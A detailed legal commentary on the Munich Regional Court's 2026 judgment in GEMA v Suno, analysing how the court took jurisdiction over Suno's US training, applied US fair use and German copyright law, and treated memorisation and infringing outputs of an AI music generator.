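# GEMA v Suno: how a Munich court applied German, EU and US copyright law to an American AI company

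## The Suno case and the rules on courts and law

GEMA v Suno is a German copyright case about AI-generated songs. The claimant, GEMA, is a collecting society, which licenses and enforces copyrights for many authors and publishers. The defendant, Suno, is an American company whose software turns a few lines of text into a finished song. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I, a court of first instance, ruled largely for GEMA. It found that Suno had infringed the copyright in six pop songs. Suno had copied the songs in the United States to train its models. In Germany it had kept those models on servers, offered them to the public and produced recordings in which a listener can recognise the originals.

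Lawyers cite the judgment as LG München I (2026), after the court's German abbreviation. The court applied US copyright law to Suno's training in the United States and German law to what happened in Germany. According to GEMA's statement on the ruling, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, no European court had previously ruled on AI training in the United States.

### The parties and the songs

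GEMA has more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers as members in Germany, and it also represents over two million rights holders worldwide. Suno develops, operates and licenses a music generator, which people in Germany reach through a website on American servers or through a mobile app. It released a beta version in July 2023, and by May 2024 more than ten million people had used it. Anyone can register for a free account, which allows ten songs a day for non-commercial use. Paid accounts cost 10 dollars a month for 500 songs or 30 dollars for 2,000, and they allow commercial use. The user types in lyrics or a description, picks a style and a title, and within seconds receives two recordings, which the court calls outputs. The case concerns versions 3.5 and 4 of the generator.

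SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a German law firm's summary in English, gives the six songs with their composers:

- "Atemlos durch die Nacht" (Kristina Bach)
- "Daddy Cool" (Frank Farian)
- "Rasputin" (Frank Farian, Fred Jay and George Reyam)
- "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" (Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd and Frank Mertens)
- the chorus of "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of…)" (David Lubega and Christian Pletschacher)

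The German broadcaster DW's report *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) also lists "Cheri Cheri Lady", which is not one of the six songs the court ruled on.

GEMA sued over the music alone, not the lyrics or the rights that record companies and performers hold in particular recordings. Because "Mambo No. 5" builds on an older piece by Pérez Prado, GEMA relied only on its chorus, which Lubega and Pletschacher had added.

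To be sure of its position, GEMA had the authors or their representatives sign supplementary agreements between September 2024 and October 2025. These gave it the exclusive right to use the songs in AI systems, both for training and in outputs. Frank Mertens, co-author of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", did not sign one, and under German law the other two authors could not grant exclusive rights in a joint work without him. But each of them could demand that an infringer stop, and could authorise GEMA to make that demand. GEMA therefore sought an injunction for these two songs and claimed damages only for the other four.

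### What neither side disputed

The parties agreed on many of the technical facts, which LG München I set out before the arguments. Suno trained its models in the United States on audio files and accompanying data that contained millions of complete recordings, including the six songs. It needed complete recordings because short excerpts do not show how a piece of music develops over several minutes.

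Suno took the six songs from YouTube by stream-ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of something that a website offers only for playback. To do this, it had to get past a protection called the rolling cipher. Every audio or video file on YouTube has a visible address, which leads to the page where anyone can play it for free, and a hidden address, which leads to where the file is stored. YouTube computes the hidden address with a complex algorithm that it changes often, so that ordinary users have trouble downloading files permanently. Suno accepted that it had circumvented this mechanism, but the parties disagreed about the legal consequences.

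Suno then combined the audio with titles, genres, lyrics and similar information from openly accessible web pages. Software cut the sound into slices of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and encoded each slice's properties, such as loudness, timbre or the presence of a voice, as numbers. This step discards some detail by design. Suno also kept backup copies of the training data. During training, a set of initially random parameters changed gradually over many rounds until the model could produce music from a prompt.

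Both sides agreed that the finished model contains no audio files, but they disagreed about whether it contains the songs in another form. Suno maintained that the model's parameters hold only general musical patterns. GEMA argued that the model had memorised the six songs, meaning that it retained them in its parameters so that it could reproduce them recognisably.

The location of the servers was also undisputed, and it was important to the case. Suno's website runs in the United States, but the service has to respond quickly because people can listen to a song while the software is still generating it. Suno therefore used an outside provider with edge servers around the world, which are placed close to users to cut the delay. For users in Germany, a copy of the model was stored on edge servers in Germany.

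Nobody disputed how GEMA had obtained its evidence. Its staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a broad style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and made 338 attempts across the six songs. They submitted one output per song to the court. Suno argued that this repetition showed GEMA had provoked the result. The court disagreed, reasoning that entering an unchanged prompt again does not steer the model.

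### From the first letter to the judgment

GEMA's lawyers sent Suno a warning letter on 17 January 2025, and GEMA sued four days later. According to GEMA, Suno had not responded to repeated requests to take a licence.

GEMA's original suit did not cover the training in the United States. GEMA added that claim on 21 October 2025, nine months into the case, and Suno objected. German procedure allows a court to admit a new claim without the defendant's consent if this helps the case run efficiently. LG München I admitted the claim because the pleadings on how the model works and on GEMA's rights in the songs were relevant to both the old claims and the new one, and hearing them together would avoid a second trial. If the court had refused, it would have had no reason to consider American law. In December 2025 GEMA clarified that the training claim concerned acts in the United States and that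 all its other claims concerned acts in Germany.

That late addition may explain why Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, said in DW that the suit was novel because GEMA did not focus on the training stage. His remark fairly describes GEMA's evidence, which consisted of outputs, but only part of what GEMA was asking for by then.

The hearing took place on 9 March 2026. The judges had the six songs and the six outputs played in the courtroom, and they heard a witness on who had written "Daddy Cool" and who could sign for its late composer. Both sides filed further written submissions that spring, and the court gave judgment on 31 July. Suno said that day that it disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal. The written reasons run to 137 pages, and the judgment was not yet final when SKW Schwarz summarised it in mid-August.

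### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Public comment on the ruling tends to confuse three matters that lawyers treat separately. International jurisdiction is a country's power to have its courts hear a dispute with foreign elements. The applicable law is the law the court uses to judge whether an act was lawful, which may be another country's. Enforcement concerns where the winning party can make the loser comply. A German court heard the claim about training but decided it under American law, and any effect of the resulting order in the United States depends on American courts.

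GEMA's own statement blurs the distinction. Its chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, said that claimants can take AI providers to European courts when those providers operate their systems in Europe. That is a point about jurisdiction, and it is accurate at least for GEMA in this case. The chairman of its supervisory board, Ralf Weigand, said that "we can now enforce our rights in countries including the United States". The judgment does not establish that. GEMA has a German court's finding that Suno broke American law and a German order to stop, which is not the same as an order that an American court will carry out.

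LG München I used the same distinction to answer an objection from international law. International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules, its power to adjudicate and its power to enforce. Only enforcement is strictly tied to territory, since a state may use coercion abroad only with the other state's consent. To rule on conduct abroad, a court needs only some genuine link between the matter and its own state. The court could therefore decide whether Suno's training in the United States was lawful while accepting that its officers have no power there.

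### Jurisdiction and double functionality

The court used German law to decide whether it could hear the case. Suno has its seat outside the EU, and the EU regulation on jurisdiction, Brussels I bis, mostly leaves cases against such defendants to national rules. The court also found no treaty that applied.

German procedural law consists largely of venue rules, which determine which court within the country should hear a case, such as Munich or Hamburg. On their face, these rules do not address whether the case belongs in Germany at all. Under an unwritten principle called double functionality, a rule that gives a particular German court jurisdiction also gives German courts international jurisdiction.

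For the claims about Germany, the relevant rule is section 32 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which gives jurisdiction over a wrongful act to the court of the district where it was committed. GEMA alleged that Suno offered its generator, with infringing results, throughout Germany, including Munich. A coherent allegation is enough to establish jurisdiction. If it later proves untrue, the claimant loses on the merits, but the court keeps its jurisdiction. The Munich court therefore had local jurisdiction, and by double functionality the German courts also had international jurisdiction.

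Section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act (VGG) sets the venue for suits by collecting societies. Under its first paragraph, they sue either in the court at the place of infringement, which courts determine through Section 32 of the Code of Civil Procedure, or in the infringer's home court. Double functionality extended to this rule even though it stands outside the Code, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already applied the principle to a venue rule in the statute on insurance contracts. Suno did not contest jurisdiction over the acts in Germany.

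Suno did object to the court's jurisdiction over the training. The court relied on the second paragraph of Section 131, which lets a collecting society bring several claims against one infringer in a single court, and read that paragraph as covering international jurisdiction too. Jurisdiction over the American claim depends on this reading because none of the training took place in Germany.

### The country-of-protection rule

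Copyright is territorial, so the songwriters behind "Rasputin" own a German copyright, an American copyright and many more, each separate and with its own scope and exceptions. Article 8(1) of the Rome II Regulation, the EU's regulation on the law governing non-contractual claims, reflects this. It requires courts to judge an infringement of intellectual property by the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. This is called the country-of-protection rule, or *Schutzlandprinzip* in German.

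The applicable law depends on the country *for* which protection is sought, not the country *in* which the case is heard. GEMA brought all its claims in a German court. In its training claim, it sought protection for the territory of the United States, so American law applied. In its other claims, it sought protection for Germany, so German law applied. As LG München I noted, courts must apply the law that Rome II designates even when it is the law of a country outside the EU.

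Suno argued that the Munich court lacked jurisdiction over the training claim because hearing it would violate the country-of-protection principle. The court rejected this argument as confusing jurisdiction with applicable law, because the principle determines only which law applies.

The court did not apply German copyright law to the training in the United States, and neither party had asked it to. GEMA claimed a breach of the reproduction right in the American Copyright Act. Suno also considered American law applicable and relied on fair use, an American defence that courts decide by weighing four factors.

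Suno could invoke fair use only for the American training. For the model on German servers, it had to rely on the EU's text and data mining exception, which permits copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the right holder has reserved that use. A finding of fair use would therefore have defeated the claim about American training but not the claims about Germany.

The country-of-protection rule covers only whether a right exists, how far it extends, what counts as infringement and what consequences follow. Whether GEMA had acquired the rights from the composers was a question of contract. The court judged this under German law, even for the American claim, because GEMA undertakes to manage the rights and so provides the service that characterises the contract. The court also weighed the evidence by German rules. It found under those rules that the model had memorised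 the songs, and it relied on that finding when it applied American law.

### How EU directives enter the case

The German law in this case has a large European component. An EU regulation such as Rome II applies directly in every member state, but a directive requires each state to achieve a certain result through its own legislation. GEMA therefore based its claims on the German Copyright Act, and the court interpreted that Act in line with the directives it implements.

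Section 16 of the Act implements Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive of 2001, which gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their works, in whole or in part, in any manner or form. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets "reproduction" uniformly for all member states. When LG München I considered whether numbers in a model can be a copy of a song, it started with the directive's wording and the Court of Justice's decisions, then applied Section 16.

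One of GEMA's claims succeeded only because of the directive. GEMA relied primarily on the right of making available to the public, which Section 19a of the Act names expressly, and lost on that point. But Article 3(1) of the directive protects communication to the public more broadly than the rights that the German Act lists by name. German courts cover the difference by recognising an unnamed right of communication under Section 15(2), and GEMA won on that basis. The text and data mining exception in Section 44b of the Act also comes from EU law, as it implements Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market.

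All member states have had to implement the same directives, so a court in Paris or Vienna could find the Munich court's reasoning on models and outputs useful, though it would not be bound by it. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the directives mean. Suno asked the Munich judges to refer the case there, but SKW Schwarz reports that they declined because they thought existing case law was clear enough.

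### The four acts

The court treated Suno's conduct as four separate acts. In the table, "VGG" means the Collecting Societies Act and "ZPO" means the Code of Civil Procedure.

| Act | Place | Basis of jurisdiction | Applicable law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: copying the songs to train the models | United States | Section 131(1) and (2) VGG with Section 32 ZPO, through double functionality | US law (17 U.S.C. §§ 106 and 107) | Infringement; no fair use |
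| Storage in the model | Edge servers in Germany | Section 131(1) VGG with Section 32 ZPO, through double functionality | German law (Section 16 Copyright Act), read in line with EU directives | Infringement by reproduction; text and data mining exception does not apply |
| Offering the service | Germany | As for storage | German law (Section 15(2) Copyright Act), read in line with EU directives | Infringement by communication to the public; claim for making available dismissed |
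| Outputs | Germany | As for storage | German law (Sections 15(2), 16 and 23 Copyright Act), read in line with EU directives | Infringement by reproduction and by communication to the public; claim for making available dismissed |

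## Why a Munich court could hear a claim about training in the United States

A court can usually hear claims about what a company based in its own country did anywhere in the world. For a foreign company, it rules only on what the company did locally. Marketa Trimble, a law professor at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, described this standard position in *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims*, published on the Transnational Litigation Blog in August 2026. On that basis, an American developer should not have to defend its American training, under American law, in a foreign court.

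Under Section 32 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the ordinary German rule for wrongful acts, the Munich judges could have ruled on the model, the service and the songs in Germany, but GEMA would have had to take the training claim elsewhere. GEMA avoided this because, as a collecting society, it could rely on Section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act (VGG). LG München I established its jurisdiction over the acts in Germany in only a few paragraphs, but took seventeen (paragraphs 118 to 134) to address its jurisdiction over the training.

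### How an infringement in Germany brought in the American claim

Section 131(1) limits a collecting society to the court at the place of infringement or the infringer's home court. If different courts have jurisdiction under that rule over several disputes with the same infringer, section 131(2) allows the society to bring all its claims in any one of them.

Within Germany this is simple. If a promoter based in Cologne puts on an unlicensed concert in Hamburg and another in Munich, subsection 1 lets GEMA sue over the Hamburg concert in Hamburg or Cologne, and over the Munich concert in Munich or Cologne. Subsection 2 lets it sue over both in Munich. The concerts can involve different songs and different kinds of infringement, because only the infringer has to be the same.

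The court applied the same steps to Suno. It already had jurisdiction under subsection 1 over Suno's offer of the generator in Munich. It then used subsection 2 to add Suno's copying in the United States, as another infringement by the same company. Because subsection 2 gave the Munich court local jurisdiction over the training claim, double functionality meant that the German courts also had international jurisdiction over it.

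This reasoning applies only if there is an infringement in Germany. The court acknowledged in paragraph 123 that if none of the acts had taken place in Germany, no German court would have had local jurisdiction, and so there would have been no international jurisdiction either. The rule therefore does not cover a developer that trains in the United States and keeps its product out of Germany. Serving German users entirely from American servers would probably not prevent the same claim, because the court based jurisdiction on Suno's offer to users in Germany, not on its edge servers.

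A coherent allegation of infringement is enough for jurisdiction, so the Munich court could apparently have kept jurisdiction over the training claim even if GEMA had lost all its German claims. That gives a lot of weight to an allegation, but the court did not have to address this problem because GEMA won most of its German claims.

The court held that Section 131 lets a collecting society combine infringements that are different from and independent of one another. This is broader than the description in Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, which presents the section as a special forum covering "related infringements abroad". If a foreign company infringes one song in Munich, the court's reading would not prevent GEMA from adding claims about the company's copying in Japan or Brazil, provided that GEMA manages the rights in those countries.

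The court's reading mainly affects companies based outside the EU. Brussels I bis governs jurisdiction over companies based in the EU, so a German venue rule cannot extend the German courts' international jurisdiction over them in the same way.

### Does "different courts" include foreign courts?

Suno argued that subsection 2 lets a society choose between courts only once another rule has established Germany's international jurisdiction over each claim. The court found no such condition in the text, nor any requirement that every infringing act take place in Germany. It treated subsection 2 like other German venue rules, which establish international jurisdiction on their own.

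The provision doesn't mention foreign countries, but this proves little because German venue rules rarely do. Tobias Lutzi, a scholar of private international law, examined the provision in *Muscles from Munich* (2026) the day after the hearing. He thought it was clearly meant to distribute cases among German courts, but found nothing in its wording that seemed to exclude an international reading. The text therefore allows the court's interpretation but gives it little support.

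Lutzi also raised a more difficult point about the wording. Subsection 2 applies only if "different courts" are competent under subsection 1. For the training claim, the relevant places under subsection 1 are where Suno copied the songs and where it has its seat, and both are in the United States. A German statute cannot make a court in Massachusetts competent. If "courts" means German courts, subsection 1 designates none for the training claim, and it is hard to see which courts GEMA could choose between.

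There are two ways around this. One is to count foreign courts as well, so that Munich is competent for the German acts, an American court for the training, and GEMA may choose Munich for both. Lutzi suggested counting Suno's other infringements too, such as streaming songs to listeners in Germany, because subsection 2 requires only that several courts be competent for proceedings against the same infringer. Suno offered its service throughout Germany, so courts in Munich, Hamburg and Berlin were all competent. GEMA could then bring "all claims" in one of them, including the one about training in the United States.

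The court did not choose between these explanations, though its remark that the acts need not all have taken place in Germany seems closer to counting foreign courts. An appeal court could find both explanations strained. Counting foreign courts means that a German statute regulates a choice between Munich and Massachusetts. Lutzi's alternative avoids that, but it relies on a website ordinarily being accessible across Germany to bring acts on another continent under the Munich court's jurisdiction.

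I think the use of double functionality is the weakest step, even if the wording is no obstacle.

In an ordinary case under Section 32, the link to Munich is that the wrongful act happened there, which also connects the claim with Germany. Under subsection 2, the link is a different act by the same company, and the training claim has no other connection with Munich.

The law firm Freshfields makes this objection in *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026) and calls the court's reading "experimental". The firm argues that when German courts inferred international jurisdiction from venue rules in earlier cases, those cases had a strong connection with Germany. The insurance rule that LG München I cited as a precedent fits that description. It lets policyholders sue their insurer where they live, so it shows that a venue rule favouring a protected group of claimants can also establish international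 jurisdiction. But those disputes concern the policyholder's own insurance, whereas GEMA's training claim concerned American copyrights and copying in America.

### A rule that once kept GEMA from suing at home

Suno also relied on the history of Section 131. The provision began in March 1962, when Germany's federal government, the Bundesregierung, proposed a new statute on collecting societies in its bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Verwertungsgesellschaften auf dem Gebiet des Urheberrechts* (1962). It became Section 17 of the Copyright Administration Act (UrhWG), and in 2016 parliament moved it into the VGG with only an editorial change.

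The government proposed that collecting societies should sue at the place of infringement because practically all of GEMA's suits over unlicensed music performances were ending up in Berlin, where it had its seat. The Berlin courts had been accepting these suits wherever the defendant lived. Organisers from other towns had to pay for the journey or for a lawyer, which usually cost far more than GEMA was demanding. Many had nobody to represent them and lost by default. The government considered this unfair and thought it bad policy for the courts of one city to decide all disputes of a certain kind.

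This meant GEMA would have needed a separate suit in each place where the same person infringed. Subsection 2 solved that problem. The example in the official reasons was an organiser who moves from town to town.

Suno and Freshfields both take this history to mean that the rule only distributes cases within Germany. LG München I replied that the legislature had deliberately used abstract language. It cited a 1969 Federal Court of Justice decision about a business that ran festival marquees to show that the rule is not limited to travelling organisers. The Munich court thought the legislature wanted to give infringers a court at the place of infringement and to make it easier for societies to pursue someone who infringes in several places. Hearing the training claim in Munich serves the second aim.

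It does less for the defendants whom the German government wanted to protect. Munich is "home territory for GEMA", as the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz points out in TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno*. Parliament introduced the rule to stop GEMA from drawing defendants to its own city, but the rule has now allowed GEMA to sue a Massachusetts company there for acts that the company committed in the United States.

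Suno is only partly comparable to the organisers of the 1960s. The drafters were worried about people who could not reasonably defend themselves against small claims. Suno had to defend the German claims in Munich anyway, and a company with more than ten million users can afford a lawyer there. But the drafters do not seem to have considered foreign infringements, so the history does not settle the question for either side.

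Section 131(1) refers to the infringer's home court, and the 1962 bill was meant to end suits at the collecting society's seat. Trimble's article on the Transnational Litigation Blog mistakenly describes the section as giving jurisdiction to the court at the society's seat. For an online service, the difference is now small in practice. A company that offers infringing songs throughout Germany infringes in every district, so GEMA can choose Munich as a place of infringement.

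### Is this an exorbitant forum?

Lawyers call a ground of jurisdiction exorbitant when it lets a court hear cases that have too little connection to its country. A common example is a *forum actoris*, a court that is available because the claimant is based there. Lutzi wrote before the judgment that applying subsection 2 internationally "would create a clearly exorbitant forum actoris for German collecting societies". He added that the special nature of collecting societies might justify it, since German law regulates them heavily and, for example, requires them to grant licences on appropriate terms.

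The court cited Lutzi's article for that justification. It reasoned that its reading does not give German courts excessive jurisdiction, because only collecting societies can use subsection 2, and they have a single purpose and are subject to strict rules. It did not mention that Lutzi had called the same reading clearly exorbitant, or that he had only suggested that it "might be justified".

Regulation does address one worry, that claimants from all over the world could bring their foreign disputes to Munich. Publishers, record companies and individual songwriters cannot use Section 131. The court also considered whether they could get around this by authorising GEMA to sue for them, as two of the writers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" had done. It saw little risk of this, because German law allows GEMA to enforce someone else's claim in its own name only if it has a legitimate interest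 of its own in doing so.

But regulation does not connect American training with Germany. The licensing duty that Lutzi mentioned was already in the 1962 bill, and the German government explained it as a necessary consequence of the collecting societies' monopoly. The duty protects those who need GEMA's licences. That may make GEMA less likely to abuse a favourable forum, but it hardly explains why a foreign company should have to accept such a forum.

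Trimble instead sees the rule as typical of a legal system that regards authors as the weaker party. In Germany only a natural person can be an author, and authors cannot transfer the copyright itself, whereas American copyrights often belong to companies. She compares Section 131 with a French provision that gives French courts jurisdiction over certain claims by composers whose music appears in films. This is a plausible reason for wanting such a forum, and it fits the purpose of subsection 2. It fits subsection 1 less well, because the government introduced that subsection to protect the organisers whom GEMA was suing.

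The court also relied on efficiency. One trial is cheaper than two, and the court noted that the public interest in the sound administration of justice also matters in international cases. GEMA's German and American claims overlapped a good deal. However, the same could be true if a record company sued over training in America and songs in Germany, and German law gives record companies no comparable rule. Efficiency is a good reason to use an existing forum, but it cannot show that the legislature created one for claims about foreign acts.

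No treaty sets a common standard for when such a forum claims too much jurisdiction. Trimble notes that countries disagreed sharply over jurisdiction in intellectual property cases during negotiations at the Hague Conference, which drafts treaties on private international law.

### The defendant's interest in a trial at home

Suno also argued that, as a general principle, courts should read narrowly any rule that lets a claimant sue outside the defendant's home country. The court found no such principle in the judgments Suno cited. In those cases, a court had jurisdiction over a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and the question was whether it could also decide other kinds of claims arising from the same facts. GEMA, by contrast, brought only tort claims.

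That reply is too dismissive of one of the cases, *Kalfelis v Schröder*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 1988. The Court of Justice said that special grounds of jurisdiction are exceptions to the rule that defendants are sued in their home courts, and that courts must interpret these exceptions strictly. But it was interpreting the Brussels Convention, the forerunner of Brussels I bis, and national rules govern a suit against an American company. Pointing this out would have been a better answer to Suno than denying that the principle exists.

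Suno also cited a 1965 decision of the Federal Court of Justice to argue that Section 131 should be read narrowly because a defendant has an interest in having the case heard at home. According to LG München I, that decision established only that a party can appeal on the ground that a court wrongly accepted international jurisdiction. That still helps Suno, because it allows a higher court to review the whole argument about Section 131.

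### Comity and the "genuine link"

*Throwing comity to the wind, German court rules that U.S. company Suno* (2026), a post on the American AI and copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, objected to a German court judging American conduct at all. It was published on the day of the ruling, before the full reasons were available. The post relied on territoriality and comity, the respect that countries' courts show for one another's laws and authority. It argued that, with rare exceptions, the law of the place where conduct occurred determines whether it was lawful.

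Suno made a similar argument under international law. To rule on conduct abroad, the court needed a "genuine link" between the matter and Germany, and it listed several kinds of link that international law recognises:

- The conduct has effects in the state, even indirect ones.
- It affects the state's own nationals.
- It threatens important legal interests of the state.
- It is conduct that the whole world condemns.

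The court chose the threat to important legal interests, which international lawyers call the protective principle, as the link to Germany. It explained very briefly that the principle applied because section 131(2) makes it easier for collecting societies to enforce the rights of many people.

The court's reference to the protective principle is not convincing as it stands. States typically invoke that principle against conduct such as counterfeiting their currency or spying on them, and the court did not say which important German interest was at risk when Suno copied six pop songs in the United States. Two other links on the court's list fit the facts better. The copying had effects in Germany, because it produced a model that Suno then stored and offered there, and it affected German songwriters. A higher court could therefore reject the reference to the protective principle and still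 find that international law permits the case.

Guadamuz makes a more specific objection on TechnoLlama. He accepts that German courts have jurisdiction over infringing songs in Germany, but he is troubled by the order that Suno stop copying the songs in the United States, where the same conduct may be fair use. He calls the jurisdiction argument "a bit strange" and doubts that it will survive scrutiny. The court's distinction between adjudicating and enforcing explains why it may rule on American conduct, but an order with a penalty of up to 250,000 euros for each breach comes closer to enforcement than a finding that Suno broke the law does.

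### The fallback: a sufficient connection with Germany

In paragraph 134, the court added a safeguard in case a higher court finds that this reading of Section 131 goes too far. It borrowed a test from Section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which gives German courts jurisdiction over defendants who have property in Germany. Read literally, that rule would let someone sue a foreigner with property there over anything, so the Federal Court of Justice also requires a sufficient connection between the dispute and Germany.

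LG München I found such a connection because GEMA has its seat in Germany and was enforcing the rights of mostly German authors, and because the infringements in Germany and abroad were closely related in substance.

Freshfields disputes the first two reasons. Its lawyers write that a claimant's seat is generally irrelevant to international jurisdiction, and that the authors' nationality should not matter when the rights in question exist only under American law. They add that if nationality had been decisive, the court would have had to treat German and non-German authors differently, which it did not do.

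These criticisms are fair, but they leave out the best of the three reasons, which is the relationship between the infringements. Suno trained the models in the United States and then stored copies of them in Germany. Both claims concerned the same six songs, and the court's finding that the models had memorised them mattered under both American and German law. A claim about unrelated copying by Suno in Japan would not have this connection. If a higher court required such a connection, it could uphold the result in this case and still prevent GEMA from bringing claims to Munich about infringements all over the world.

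If Section 131(2) applies only within Germany, the fallback cannot establish jurisdiction, because the Federal Court of Justice uses the connection test only to limit a ground of jurisdiction that already exists.

### What "exclusive" means for foreign judgments

GEMA wanted to rely on Section 23 if Section 131 did not cover the training. Suno answered that Section 131 is exclusive, so no other rules could apply. This was in some tension with Suno's main argument, that Section 131 could not give German courts jurisdiction over purely foreign acts. Suno was also claiming that the same section could take away jurisdiction they would otherwise have over those acts.

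Lutzi had anticipated this dispute. He pointed out that, in other contexts, legal authors have warned against treating an exclusive local venue as an exclusive international one, because this could make it impossible to recognise foreign judgments. German courts recognise a foreign judgment only if the foreign court would have had jurisdiction under German rules, applied as if they were that country's own, so a more exclusive German rule means that fewer foreign courts meet this condition.

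If Section 131 is internationally exclusive, the effect on a case like Suno's would be limited. German courts could still recognise an American judgment against Suno, because the company is based in the United States and the training happened there. But if GEMA sued in Japan over the American training alone, because Suno had money there, German courts could not recognise the Japanese judgment.

Under the same test, the court's reading of subsection 2 could also work against German companies. For example, a Japanese collecting society might sue a German company in Tokyo over music used in Japan and add a claim about copying in Germany. If subsection 2 also covers foreign societies, a German court asked to recognise the Japanese judgment would find it hard to call the Tokyo court's jurisdiction excessive, because the Munich court had claimed the same power over Suno.

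LG München I had already accepted jurisdiction on other grounds, so it did not decide whether Section 131 excludes Section 23. If a higher court rejects the Munich court's reading of Section 131(2), it will have to decide that question before it can dismiss the training claim for lack of jurisdiction.

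## How the court applied US copyright law to the training

According to CMS, a law firm that tracks the case, Suno also argued that the Munich court lacked jurisdiction to assess fair use. Once the judges accepted jurisdiction over the training claim, they had to assess fair use. Paragraphs 419 to 553 of the judgment read much like an American copyright opinion and quote the US Supreme Court at length, but the judges applied German law where American rules did not fit a German trial.

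### Why an EU regulation can lead to American law

Article 3 of Rome II requires courts to apply whatever law the regulation designates, even if it is not the law of an EU member state. Lawyers call such a regulation a *loi uniforme* because it gives courts one set of rules for all foreign cases. A German judge therefore uses the same Article 8 for an American copyright as for a French one, whether or not American courts would apply German law in return.

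LG München I applied German law to GEMA's contracts and the weighing of the evidence, but American law to the burden of proof. It reasoned that a rule on who must prove a fact belongs with the substantive rule that makes the fact relevant. This split benefited GEMA, which could rely on the finding of memorisation under German rules, while American law required Suno to prove that its training had not harmed the market for the songs.

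### How the judges established American law

Under Section 293 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, the court must find out foreign law itself, including how the foreign country's courts apply it, whereas in an English court the parties normally have to prove foreign law much as they prove facts. German judges may commission an expert or do their own research, and they may consider time and cost when choosing.

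The court refused Suno's request for an expert opinion. It had the text of the Copyright Act and the American decisions that the parties had filed. It also used the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, which has databases and treatises on American copyright. The judges added that a German court can and must interpret foreign law independently where foreign courts have not yet given guidance.

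The refusal is easier to defend for US copyright law than for the law of a country with few published decisions, but an expert could have pointed out gaps in the court's analysis. The judges discussed two American rulings on AI training, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but left out *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* explains that this February 2025 decision was the first in which an American court reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data. The decision went against the AI company, so leaving it out did not hurt Suno. The court's discussion of bad faith also had a gap, which did hurt Suno.

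### GEMA's right to sue over American copyrights

American law protects original works fixed in a tangible form, and the Supreme Court requires only a "creative spark" for originality. The Munich court had already found the six songs original under European standards, and it relied on the same findings because the American threshold is no higher. Section 104 of the Copyright Act extends protection to published works by foreign authors.

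GEMA also needed standing, the right to bring the claim. Under 17 U.S.C. § 501(b), the owner of an exclusive right may sue. GEMA easily met this requirement for four of the songs because it held exclusive rights in them.

For "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", only two of the three co-authors had signed. The court cited a 2025 Californian ruling, *Tempo Music Investments v. Miley Cyrus*, for the rule that American co-authors can sue separately and can pass this right to a successor. The precedent does not fit GEMA's position well, because Tempo had bought a share in a song's copyright, while GEMA, on the court's own analysis, had received only permission to pursue the co-authors' claims. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), a federal appeals court in California held that a copyright owner cannot transfer the right to sue without also transferring an exclusive right in the work. A German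 court could reply that its own procedural law decides who may enforce another person's claim, but the Munich judges based GEMA's standing on American law. Suno therefore has a reasonable argument that GEMA lacked standing for these two songs.

Suno also argued more broadly that only the Harry Fox Agency, a US music licensing organisation, could sue, because Suno suspected that GEMA had transferred its American online rights to the agency. GEMA replied that the agency only passes on licence offers and grants licences on GEMA's behalf. The court called Suno's account speculative, because the GEMA yearbook Suno had submitted did not support it.

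GEMA also filed the training claim in time. US law allows three years to file a copyright suit. Suno said it had collected the recordings between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, and GEMA added the claim in October 2025.

### The copies at issue

The Copyright Act gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work. The court found that Suno had reproduced the songs by downloading them, converting and formatting the files for training, and making backups. Suno argued that some of these were only copies of copies, but the court considered that irrelevant. American courts also count intermediate copies as reproductions. These are copies that a company makes as a step towards another product and never shows to anyone.

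The court did not decide whether the trained model is itself a copy under American law, because GEMA had made that claim only for Germany. The American infringement therefore consisted of making audio files on Suno's computers. Suno did not deny making them, so the claim depended almost entirely on fair use.

### The two American precedents

Fair use allows someone to copy a protected work without permission when this serves the aims of copyright. Under 17 U.S.C. § 107, judges consider at least four factors:

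1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. The nature of the copied work
3. How much of the work the user copied, and how important that part is
4. The effect on the work's potential market or value

They then weigh the results together.

Suno relied mainly on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which two federal judges in San Francisco decided in June 2025. Both judges found that training a language model on books was highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. Sullivan's *Open Books, Narrow Rulings*, an American law firm's commentary, calls each ruling a limited victory for the AI company.

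In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's models was fair use. He noted several times that the authors had not alleged any infringing outputs. He also held that Anthropic had infringed by downloading pirated books to build a permanent library. The parties settled the claims over the pirated books, and the American court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. SKW Schwarz puts the settlement at about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly 482,000 books, or nearly 1.5 billion dollars in total.

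In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought training on protected books without permission would usually be unlawful, because AI can flood the market with competing works. He ruled for Meta only because the authors had no evidence of this harm. Even when their expert used prompts designed to extract the training text, Meta's model returned at most 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books.

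The Munich judges distinguished both cases from this one because Suno had produced recordings substantially similar to the songs in response to GEMA's simple prompts. Judge Alsup had written that if the outputs had infringed, the authors "would have a different case".

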